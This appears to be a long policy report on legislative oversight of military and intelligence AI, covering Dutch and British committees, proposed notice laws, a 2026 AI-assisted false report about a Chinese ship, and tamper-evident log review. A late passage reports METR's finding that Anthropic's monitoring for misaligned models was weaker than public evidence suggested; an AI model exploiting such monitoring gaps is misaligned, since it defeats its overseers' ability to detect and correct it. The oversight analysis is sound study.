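Expert bodies have problems too. The CTIVD's chair stepped down in early 2024 after relations inside the organization broke down, and the CIVD asked the prime minister whether the trouble had put national security at risk. He replied that an interim chair had resolved the trouble. The CTIVD also lacked suitable premises, which affected its work.

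### Britain's committee of nine

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house appoints its own members. Ministers can't serve on the committee, and the members choose their chair. The Official Secrets Act makes it a crime for members to disclose intelligence information without authority.

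The committee may examine the spending, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies. A memorandum agreed with the prime minister adds parts of other departments. But the committee can demand information about a particular operation only if the prime minister asks it to look into that operation, or if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest. Otherwise it depends on what the agencies volunteer. If a British agency used an AI system in a current operation, the committee would normally have no right to the log.

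Ministers can also refuse the committee's requests. The *Justice and Security Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) say that agency heads held this veto before 2013 and that the act moved it to ministers. Ministers may withhold details of sources, methods or operations if they think national security requires it, and those categories cover most of the useful information in an AI log. The notes describe the power as wide but say the government expects to use it sparingly.

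The committee's strength is that it publishes much of what it finds. Its 2015 report on privacy helped bring about a new surveillance law the following year. In 2023 it reported that, until recently, the agencies had not recognized that countering Chinese interference in Britain was their job.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes the several rounds of redaction that each committee report goes through. The agencies ask for cuts, and the committee makes them explain what harm publication would do. If the committee rejects a request and an agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case to the committee in person. The prime minister then makes the final decision. Asterisks show readers where each cut was made.

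The government also consults the committee about redactions to other papers. In February 2026 the House of Commons demanded documents about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Officials refer proposed national security redactions to the committee, and in November Little (2026), the senior official at the Cabinet Office, told the committee's chair that another batch was coming. This lets a small group check whether the government is citing security to hide embarrassing material, even when the public can't see the text.

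### The Russia report

The prime minister, who has the final say over the committee's reports, can delay them as well as censor them. In 2017 the committee began to investigate Russian interference in British politics. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says the report was due to be published in March 2019 but was delayed until after that December's election, apparently because of its conclusions rather than any secrets in it. By convention the prime minister responds within ten days, as the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) noted when it submitted a later report on Iran. But the act sets no deadline, just as American law set none for Gabbard's security instructions.

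The election then caused a second delay, because the committee ceases to exist when Parliament dissolves and only a new committee could publish the report. The government did not set one up until July 2020. The new committee's members chose Julian Lewis as chair over the government's preferred candidate, and Boris Johnson's government expelled him from the parliamentary party for five months. Lewis remained chair, and the committee published the report that July.

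### Staff employed by the government

The British committee's staff work for its members but are Cabinet Office employees. The committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office, so the department controls the budget of people who scrutinize it.

In 2013 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee had funding for about 15 staff. By 2024 the Cabinet Office had cut that to nine, while two Cabinet Office units that the committee oversees had more than doubled in size. In May 2025 the committee announced an "oversight crisis" (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). Its chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards on the committee's independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*. In its annual report that December, the committee said it had at times been unable to perform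 its legal functions.

The committee has an interest in asking for more money, but the staffing figures support its complaint. A minister, Jarvis (2026), says in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that the government has since agreed to the increase the committee requested. The committee also wants an office outside the Cabinet Office, which would probably require a change in the law.

### What could carry over to Congress

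| | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Leaders of the five largest parties, with room for two more | Nine, from both houses |
| How members qualify | Automatically, as party leaders | Nomination by the prime minister |
| Staff | Eight in 2024 | Funding for nine in 2024–25 |
| Meetings | 35 in 2024 | 35 in the two years to March 2025 |
| Current operations | Ministers answer questions about them | Only if the prime minister asks or an agency volunteers |
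| Publication | Annual list of meetings and topics | Full reports with marked redactions |

Neither country requires politicians to undergo a background check before joining its committee. Congress doesn't either, so the main differences are in what happens after members join.

Congress could adopt three features of these committees without a parliamentary system. Staff would be the easiest to copy. Giving the Gang of Eight the Dutch committee's eight staff would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 3.9 to 7.7 percent at the illustrative rate. If 200 insiders already knew the secret, the total chance would rise only from 64.7 to 66.1 percent. In return, the leaders would have someone to consult, which they lacked after 2001. Congress could also keep minutes, as the Dutch committee does, and require agency heads to defend disputed redactions in person, as Britain does.

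An expert body like the CTIVD could also work in the United States, although Congress would have to decide who appoints its members and whether it belongs to the legislature. Inspectors general already do similar work, but they are part of the agencies they investigate.

Ministers' accountability would be harder to reproduce in the United States. Dutch ministers answer to the committee in person and can lose their jobs if parliament no longer has confidence in them, as Plasterk nearly did. Congress can remove a cabinet secretary only by impeachment. It also could not easily threaten its own members with prosecution, because the Speech or Debate Clause protects what they say in the chamber. British members of Parliament have a similar privilege.

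The British method of choosing members would be a step backward for Congress, which picks its own overseers. Under it, the president would nominate the people who check his secret programs, and he could delay their work by delaying the nominations. But Britain also uses members who are not party leaders, who have more time to read and may have less to gain from leaking information that embarrasses a rival. In Congress, this would favor briefing the intelligence committees' own leaders and staff over the leaders of the two parties.

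## Proposals to notify Congress of high-risk military and intelligence AI

Congress can't oversee a risky AI system that it doesn't know about. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has proposed a law that would require the president to personally approve such systems and tell Congress about them. She modeled it on the covert action statute. Deeks was deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022.

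### Deeks's AI Determination

The highest-risk tools, according to Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, include those that could:

- start an armed conflict or the use of nuclear weapons autonomously
- start the use of physical force autonomously
- lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people
- cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them

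She suggests writing a broader test into law. It would cover any tool that poses a significant risk of loss of life, or whose unauthorized disclosure could foreseeably do serious damage to America's diplomatic or military relations.

Before authorizing such a tool, the president would have to sign a short "AI Determination" describing the tool and naming the agencies allowed to use it. The document would also state that the tool is necessary to promote national security, that using it would not break the law, and that the benefits outweigh the risks.

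The president would then have to notify "certain congressional committees" within a short time. A covert action finding generally goes to Congress before the action starts, but under Deeks's proposal an agency could already be using the tool when the committees heard about it. The president would then have to keep the committees informed about the tool's use, including significant failures and changes. Deeks also suggests banning high-risk AI that is likely to influence American politics or public opinion, which would limit the government's use of deepfakes.

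She expects much of the benefit to come from inside the executive branch. Several administrations have had a group of lawyers from different agencies review draft covert action findings, and she thinks AI Determinations would lead to a similar review, even if nobody in Congress read them.

Deeks leaves several choices open. If a presidential signature proved too slow, cabinet-level officials could sign for the AI their own agencies deploy and report to the committees that oversee those agencies. Congress could lengthen or shorten the list of covered tools. It could also pass separate laws for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which have different missions, legal powers and oversight committees.

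She does not say whether the law should include a Gang of Eight option. One of her tests is whether disclosure would cause serious damage, and a president could argue that any tool meeting that test is too sensitive for the full committees. If Congress copied the covert action statute without changing its Gang of Eight provision, limited notification might become the usual practice for the most dangerous AI.

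The word "autonomously" could also exclude many systems. A language model that drafts a target nomination does not use force by itself, even if an officer spends only a minute approving the draft. The broader test about loss of life would probably cover the model, but an agency that wanted to avoid the process could argue that the risk came from the officer's decision.

### The double black box

Deeks developed the proposal in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. Engineers call a system a black box if they can see what goes in and what comes out but not how it works. Many AI models fit that description, and government secrecy also hides their use. The people who normally check secret policy, such as legislators, judges, government lawyers and inspectors general, therefore face both obstacles.

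The book describes how legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether officials used AI to write an important intelligence report. As Patel (2025) explains in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, her review of the book, they may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that Congress will be eager to investigate, since both parties see AI as a key to competing with China.

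The book's framework goes further than the 2023 article. The law it proposes would add a notice requirement for certain AI decisions, similar to the one in the War Powers Resolution, and prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. It would also create a Joint Committee on AI, which would partly settle who gets the notices. Outside Congress, Deeks suggests an expert board with access to classified information, possibly modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. She also wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it tests the data.

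Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's program on liberty and national security, thinks reporting to Congress would improve on the current situation. But she asks whether members and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate the reports. She would require minimum staffing for the agencies' internal watchdogs and let them answer directly to the committees. These changes would help more with secrecy than with the opacity of the models. An AI log has the same limit, since it records a model's inputs and outputs but does not fully explain the outputs.

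### What the law already requires

Several existing laws cover some military and intelligence AI, though most don't mention AI. For example, the covert action statute already applies to an AI system used in a covert action. Deeks intends her proposal for uses that no existing law covers.

| Subject | What Congress must hear about | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities | Significant planned activities and significant failures | Intelligence committees | "Currently", with no fixed deadline |
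| Military cyber operations | Operations the law classes as sensitive | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Autonomous weapons | Approval and deployment of lethal systems | Defense committees | Every year through 2029 |
| Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons | Changes to the policy | Defense committees | Within 30 days |

The first duty, from the National Security Act, is the broadest. It applies to every department that does intelligence work, including the military. Agencies must also give the intelligence committees material they request. Both obligations are subject to the same "due regard" clause that officials used to justify limited briefings after 2001. The agencies also decide, at least at first, what counts as significant.

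The rules on autonomous weapons come from the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The 2026 act appears to add a notice requirement for when the Pentagon waives its policy. Neither that act nor the intelligence authorization act passed with it appears to require notice when a language model contributes to a serious error. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would have the defense secretary create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon could learn more about its models from contractors' reports, but the reports would help Congress only if Congress received them.

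The executive branch has also loosened its own rules. In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum on national security AI (NSM-25). According to Patel, it required agencies to inventory their AI systems with a high impact on rights or safety each year. Agency oversight staff also had to report annually to the heads of their agencies and publish as much as practicable. President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

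The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability. The privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). NSM-25 did not guarantee Congress the inventories either, but a committee would have known they existed and could have asked for them. The policy that NSPM-11 ordered, with its own reporting requirements, was due by September 3.

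The Pentagon may also lack the staff to produce good reports. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship. The report was false, and the analyst who wrote it had used AI, CNN revealed on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

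*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest details. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary, checked intelligence.

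Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation only after they looked more closely at the intelligence behind it. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions.

The account depends on anonymous sources, and a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting. People caught the error before anyone boarded, which is some evidence that human checks can work. But they caught it very late, and CNN found no single standard in the military or the intelligence agencies for verifying AI output.

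### What Congress knew about the ship

No public evidence shows that any congressional committee heard about the ship before CNN's story. Within days, three senior Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They were Mark Warner of the Intelligence Committee, Jack Reed of the Armed Services Committee and Chris Coons of the subcommittee that funds the military. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes much of the letter.

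The senators cited only public reports. They asked Hegseth and Clayton to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and a deadly strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated map data. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures.

Warner belongs to the Gang of Eight, so the letter may mean that officials had not told even the eight leaders. But even if he had received a secret briefing, he would have had to cite public reports in an open letter. If the committees had heard nothing, the agencies would need to explain why, because a false report that sent aircraft toward a Chinese ship seems to fit any ordinary reading of "significant intelligence failure".

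Deeks's law might not have helped. A chatbot that summarizes a ship's manifest does not use force, and before the spring of 2026 few officials would have called it a significant risk to life. If nobody had classed it as high-risk, the law would not have required a signed presidential determination or reports of failures.

### The request for White House chatbot records

In a letter dated October 28, 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, tried to get AI records directly from the White House. They told Trump to preserve prompts that he and his staff had given chatbots in their official work, along with the answers. They cited the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official records public property.

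The letter followed a Time report about a December 2025 Oval Office meeting between Trump and Elon Musk. An official who was present said Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. No evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the raid a few weeks later (The Korea Times, 2026, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*).

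In their letter, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) complain that Trump "consulted Grok—but not Congress". The complaint is partisan, and the letter also attacks Musk at length, but the complaint has some merit on secrecy. Trump later justified telling nobody in Congress about the raid by saying that Congress leaks. If Time's account is right, Musk, whose company supplies AI to the military, was in the room when the president asked Grok about capturing Maduro. The question didn't reveal a plan or a date, but if Grok was running on the company's ordinary servers, a copy of the conversation may also have been stored outside the government.

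Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted it to cover record keeping, vendor contracts, cybersecurity, access to the data and any past incidents that had raised concerns. They also asked about limits on entering classified information. The only known response came before the deadline, when a White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. There is no public sign that the briefing took place.

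As members of the minority, the two men could not compel one. Cortellessa noted that both were in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House in the November midterms, and a chair can issue subpoenas. The Presidential Records Act is less useful to them because it requires a president to keep records but doesn't give Congress a right to read them while he is in office.

A similar question arises in the ship case. The National Archives says agencies should keep AI prompts and results as records if they rely on them for decisions or official business, but Wilkinson reports that each agency decides when a use meets that standard. An analyst's conversation that led to an intelligence report should clearly qualify. If nobody kept it, overseers could not establish what went wrong, even if the law required notice.

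### The ship case under three notice rules

Suppose a law had required the Pentagon to report a serious AI failure within 48 hours of discovering it. Congress could have sent that report to the Gang of Eight, to the full intelligence committees, or to a compartment that included technical staff. In the comparison below, the compartment has 14 people: the eight chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence and armed services committees in both chambers, and six cleared employees who understand language models. The last row excludes leaks by insiders and uses the illustrative leak rate of 0.5 percent per person per year over five months, roughly the time between the incident and CNN's story.

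| | Eight leaders | Full committees | Compartment with technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Party leaders and intelligence committee leaders | About 120 members and staff | Eight committee leaders and six specialists |
| What they learn first | A spoken account of the near miss | A written notice, then a briefing | The notice and the AI log |
| When | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours; documents perhaps weeks later | Within 48 hours; log within days |
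| Could they find the cause? | Only if officials had found it and said so | Probably, if staff obtained the log | Probably, if a usable log existed |
| Chance that one of them leaks | 1.7% | 22% | 2.9% |

The eight leaders would have heard the most important fact, that the military had almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report. They could have raised it directly with the president, but they would have struggled to learn why it happened. An official could have told them that a chatbot had "hallucinated" (made something up), and none of them could have checked whether that was true.

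The cause matters because different errors need different remedies. The chatbot may have misread a correct manifest, or the manifest may have been wrong. A misleading intercept could have distorted the answer, or the analyst may have asked a question that assumed the cargo was suspicious. The log would help a specialist tell which of these happened. She could also rerun the request repeatedly on the same version of the model to see how often it made the mistake. If it did so every time, other analysts might be circulating the same kind of error.

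The full committees could also have reached that point, as the Senate committee's staff did with the CIA's interrogation records. But they would first have had to learn that a log existed, and an agency could have cited "due regard" for the signals intelligence in it. Committees that oversee only intelligence would have seen the analyst's intelligence report but not the military operation that followed from it. The separate defense and intelligence laws that Deeks suggests could make this gap worse if each department thought the other should report.

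The compartment gives the best chance of finding the cause at little added risk, but it leaves more than a hundred legislators unaware of a problem they might need to fix with legislation. Members of the compartment could also be as isolated as Jane Harman was when she asked the CIA not to destroy its tape. To avoid that, the full committees could receive a one-page notice that an AI-assisted report had nearly caused a boarding, without the ship's name or the intercept, while the compartment read the log.

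Secrecy would not have been a strong reason to choose the shortest list in this case. The false report had already circulated across the military, and CNN found four people willing to discuss it. If 1,000 insiders knew and each had the illustrative leak rate, the chance of a leak within five months would already have been about 88 percent. Telling 120 more people would have raised it to about 90 percent. The signals intelligence in the log deserved more protection because presumably fewer people had seen it.

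None of the three rules would have stopped the operation, because the episode was over before any notice was due, but they could have helped prevent the next error. By September, when the public learned of the ship, the military had been using such tools for months without any known outside investigation of what had gone wrong.

### Whether AI use is too frequent to report

A covert action is a distinct event that a president can approve and describe. Patel objects that AI systems may run around the clock in the background, for example to support commanders in a battle, so there is no obvious moment to notify Congress. The volume of use supports her objection. The military's unclassified platform alone has received tens of millions of prompts, and no committee could read a notice about each one.

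Deeks's proposal partly avoids this difficulty because the president would sign for each tool rather than each use. That might mean dozens of notices a year instead of millions. Frequent updates could still require many notices. If eight suppliers each released four new versions a year and every version counted as a significant change, the committees would receive 32 notices a year, not counting any about failures.

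Notice of a tool also reveals little about how people use it. Congress could have known for a year that Special Operations Command had a chatbot and still not have expected the false report. Patel says Congress would have to set criteria for which AI-assisted decisions or incidents it should hear about. It could, for example, require notice when an agency withdraws an AI-assisted report after commanders have begun to act on it. That rule would have covered the ship case regardless of how officials had classified the chatbot, and it should produce few enough notices for committees to read.

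A rule based on incidents works only if someone notices the error and admits it. If the military had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, officials might have blamed bad intelligence without mentioning AI. Analysts may also become less willing to report mistakes if each one goes to Congress. Requiring notice of both tools and incidents would therefore work better than requiring either alone, since a committee that knew which tools a command used could ask about them when something went wrong.

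### Whether the signature would become routine

The other main worry, with good reason, is that presidents would sign whatever their staff put in front of them. President Bush renewed his surveillance program about every 45 days for years, and President Reagan used a 1980 finding to send Stinger missiles to Afghanistan in 1986. A president could sign one determination covering all language models used for intelligence analysis, and Congress would learn almost nothing from it.

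The surveillance program is also the best evidence for requiring a signature, because its regular renewal deadline gave James Comey a chance to refuse to sign in 2004. A signature seems most useful when it expires and someone who has read the file must certify it again. Deeks's article does not propose an expiry date for the AI Determination, but Congress could add one.

Letting cabinet officials sign would make it easier to consider each tool separately, but it would also give the decision to people with a strong interest in approving them. Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced his AI strategy in January 2026, in a speech quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Trump also told agencies in his memorandum to adopt AI faster, so requiring his signature might not be much more of a check, though it would make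 it harder for him to say later that he hadn't known about the tool.

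## Ways to review AI logs without circulating copies

Governments can protect an AI log by keeping the list of overseers short, or by letting more people check the log while limiting what each could leak. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.5 percent per person per year, 120 readers are about 12 times as likely as eight to produce a leak within a year. But if each of the 120 sees only a few hundred entries, while each of the eight has a copy of all ten million, leaks from the larger group would probably do less damage.

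### Reading rooms, samples, summaries and searches

The simplest precaution is a supervised reading room. An overseer leaves her phone outside and reads the log at a terminal with no printer, internet connection or USB port. She leaves with only what she remembers. At a minute per entry, she might read 400 entries in a day. The Dutch intelligence committee reads its secret papers under supervision for a similar reason. The overseer could still describe an alarming entry to a reporter. Whoever runs the terminal can also see which entries she opened.

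To learn how often analysts tell a model to ignore contrary reports, an overseer can read a random sample. If it happens in one entry in 1,000, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 95%

Reading the sample would take about 50 hours. If the log has ten million entries, a leak of the whole sample would expose 0.03 percent of them. But the sample has the same 0.03 percent chance of including any particular entry, such as the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship, so sampling is good for finding recurring problems but nearly useless for finding a single disaster. The overseer must draw the sample herself, because an agency that chose the entries could leave out the embarrassing ones.

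More people can safely read a redacted summary, which might include the fact that a user dropped a contrary report but omit the report's source. The weakness is that an official decides what to leave out. Cleared staff could compare a few randomly chosen summaries with the original log entries to see whether the omissions protect sources or the agency's reputation.

An overseer can also send a question into the secure network and get back only a number. Software there might count the entries in which a user asked the model to leave a report it had cited out of a draft, and return "412", so nobody outside the network sees a source's name. A series of narrow questions can still reveal secrets. If six of a unit's entries mention an informant, and only five do when the search excludes entries that mention the docks, then one entry mentions both. Statistical agencies often refuse to release very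 small counts for this reason. Overseers can't always accept that rule, because even one unlawful strike matters, so a very small count might instead entitle them to read the entries in the reading room.

### How hashing exposes deletions

All of these methods fail if someone has secretly removed the worst entries. A hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code, can expose the removal. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character code. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody has found a practical way to make two texts with the same code.

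To protect a log, the software hashes each entry together with the previous entry's code. The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What the software hashes | Code | Code if someone deletes entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Entry 2 and the previous code | a940 | No entry |
| 3 | Entry 3 and the previous code | 03fb | d26a |

The last code depends on every entry before it. At midnight the agency sends that code, 03fb, to an outside body such as a court or the Government Accountability Office. A year later an auditor recalculates the chain from the stored log. If she gets d26a instead, somebody has changed the log since the agency sent the code. Without the outside copy, the agency could delete entry 2, recalculate every later code and show her an unbroken chain.

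The outside body learns almost nothing from the code. An attacker who suspected what a short entry said could hash guesses until one matched the code, but adding a long random number to each entry prevents this. Lodging the code also makes sampling safer, because if the overseer announces which entries she wants only after the agency has lodged it, the agency can't alter them unnoticed.

A mismatch doesn't show what the missing entry said or who removed it. The chain also doesn't protect an entry until the agency lodges a code. If the agency lodged codes only at midnight, an analyst could make a request at 02:10 and delete the entry at 02:20 without being detected. Hourly codes would be better because they would shorten this gap.

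### A design for secret court orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a more ambitious system, designed for American court orders that let the police obtain people's data from technology companies. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders and forbid the company to tell the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to unseal them and proposed a public cover sheet for each one.

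In the 2018 design, a judge who signs an order also posts a "commitment" to a public ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, hiding the order but preventing the judge from changing it later. She also posts the date the seal expires, so the public knows when to demand that the court unseal the order. The law enforcement agency then posts a commitment to its request for data, along with a zero-knowledge argument, which shows mathematically that the request matches a judge's order without revealing anything else about either document. The company does the same for the data it hands over.

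The researchers assumed that agencies and companies might cheat. They cited a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, the prosecutor's requests would not have matched any genuine court order.

The system can also produce national statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, without any court seeing another's figures. Frankle and colleagues found that even simple calculations were too slow when hundreds of judges' computers took part directly, and one judge going offline would have stalled the process. They therefore had each judge split her figure into 12 encoded shares, one for each regional appeals court, and had 12 servers do the calculation. They built this version and concluded that it ran efficiently enough for the roughly 900 federal judges. In a statement published by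 MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018), Smith called the design a proof of concept and hoped court administrators would embrace it, but there is no public sign that they have.

An agency could use the same tools to prove that an authorized officer approved every target nomination, or to help count such approvals across several agencies. The tools work well for facts recorded in a fixed form, such as a time or an approver's identity. They can't show whether an analyst had a good reason to drop a report, because someone has to read the entry to judge that.

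The court design also relies on several witnesses. The judge, the agency and the company each see part of a transaction, so each can report the others. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't force anyone to log honestly, and that an agency and a company acting together could post nothing. On a classified network, the agency may be the only witness to its own log.

### Splitting the key among overseers

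If overseers keep their own copy of a log, they can encrypt it and divide the key so that none of them can open it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It uses the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

y = 7 + 2x + x^2

It then gives each of five overseers one point on the curve: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Any three overseers can reconstruct the curve and find the key, 7. Two overseers can't, because curves through their two points could cross the vertical axis anywhere. Real keys are very large numbers, and real systems use a form of arithmetic in which two overseers can learn nothing about the key from their shares.

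If each share has a 2 percent chance of compromise, and the compromises are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three of the five is

10 × 0.02^3 × 0.98^2 + 5 × 0.02^4 × 0.98 + 0.02^5 ≈ 0.008%

If each overseer instead held a full copy, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent.

The calculated risk depends heavily on the assumption of independence. All five overseers might store their shares on the same flawed device, or rely on one technician whom a spy could bribe. Even a 0.1 percent chance that a single event would expose three shares is about 13 times the calculated risk.

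Three refusals also block access, so the number of shares required is a political choice as well as a technical one. Suppose each member of the Gang of Eight, four from each party, held one share. Either party could block access if opening the log took five shares, and either could open it without the other if it took four. The four-share rule seems better for oversight, since the president's party will often have a reason to refuse.

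Splitting the key doesn't stop an authorized reader from disclosing what the log contains once it is open. A separate key for each month would at least limit how much one opening reveals. The agency's administrators can still read the original log, whatever the overseers do with their copy.

### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have begun to let a few outsiders inspect confidential records on company premises. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access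 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research and Transluce have published detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
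|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Selected evaluations and a handful of models |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
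| What evaluators may reveal about the limits | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected their conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently,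 according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Evaluators can leak information too, so METR (2026) limits what each employee could give away by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the people evaluating an unreleased model can read its output, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practice answering awkward questions. METR also warns them about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge, as a soldier is accused of doing over the Venezuela raid. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a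 key for using public models, but it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### What the redactions left out

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how a redacted report can mislead. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without employee-like access. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

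Anthropic removed much more from a later report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. So the redactions did not prevent METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions, but readers largely have to trust METR that they are right.

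Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted research report. The company declined on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity. Byrne (2026) repeated the request the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking to receive the report by December 11, this time in confidence. He argued that a good reason to withhold material from the public does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Senator Warner and Representative Himes could make the same argument about the intelligence report that Gabbard's office refused to show them. Sharing the material would be risky for Anthropic because it could be worth a great deal to a competitor, but a supervised reading room would reduce that risk.

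Evaluators can also check whether redactions are justified. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risks and assessed the scope of the redactions and the company's stated reasons for them. A small team of cleared staff could do the same for Congress, so that members who saw only a summary would know whether an independent reviewer thought the redactions were fair.

These companies chose to admit evaluators, and the arrangements mostly protect commercial secrets. Leaked government logs can get informants killed, which justifies stricter control over what leaves the building, but not less access for inspectors inside it. An agency that admits inspectors voluntarily can stop doing so, so Congress would also need to put their rights in law.

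### Missing entries and missed searches

Reviewers cannot recover an entry that nobody made, but a second record can reveal some of the gaps. If a cloud contractor counts 10,400 requests to a model in one day and the agency's log contains 10,000, an inspector can ask about the other 400. But the contractor may be reluctant to embarrass the agency, and neither record would include a question typed into a private phone.

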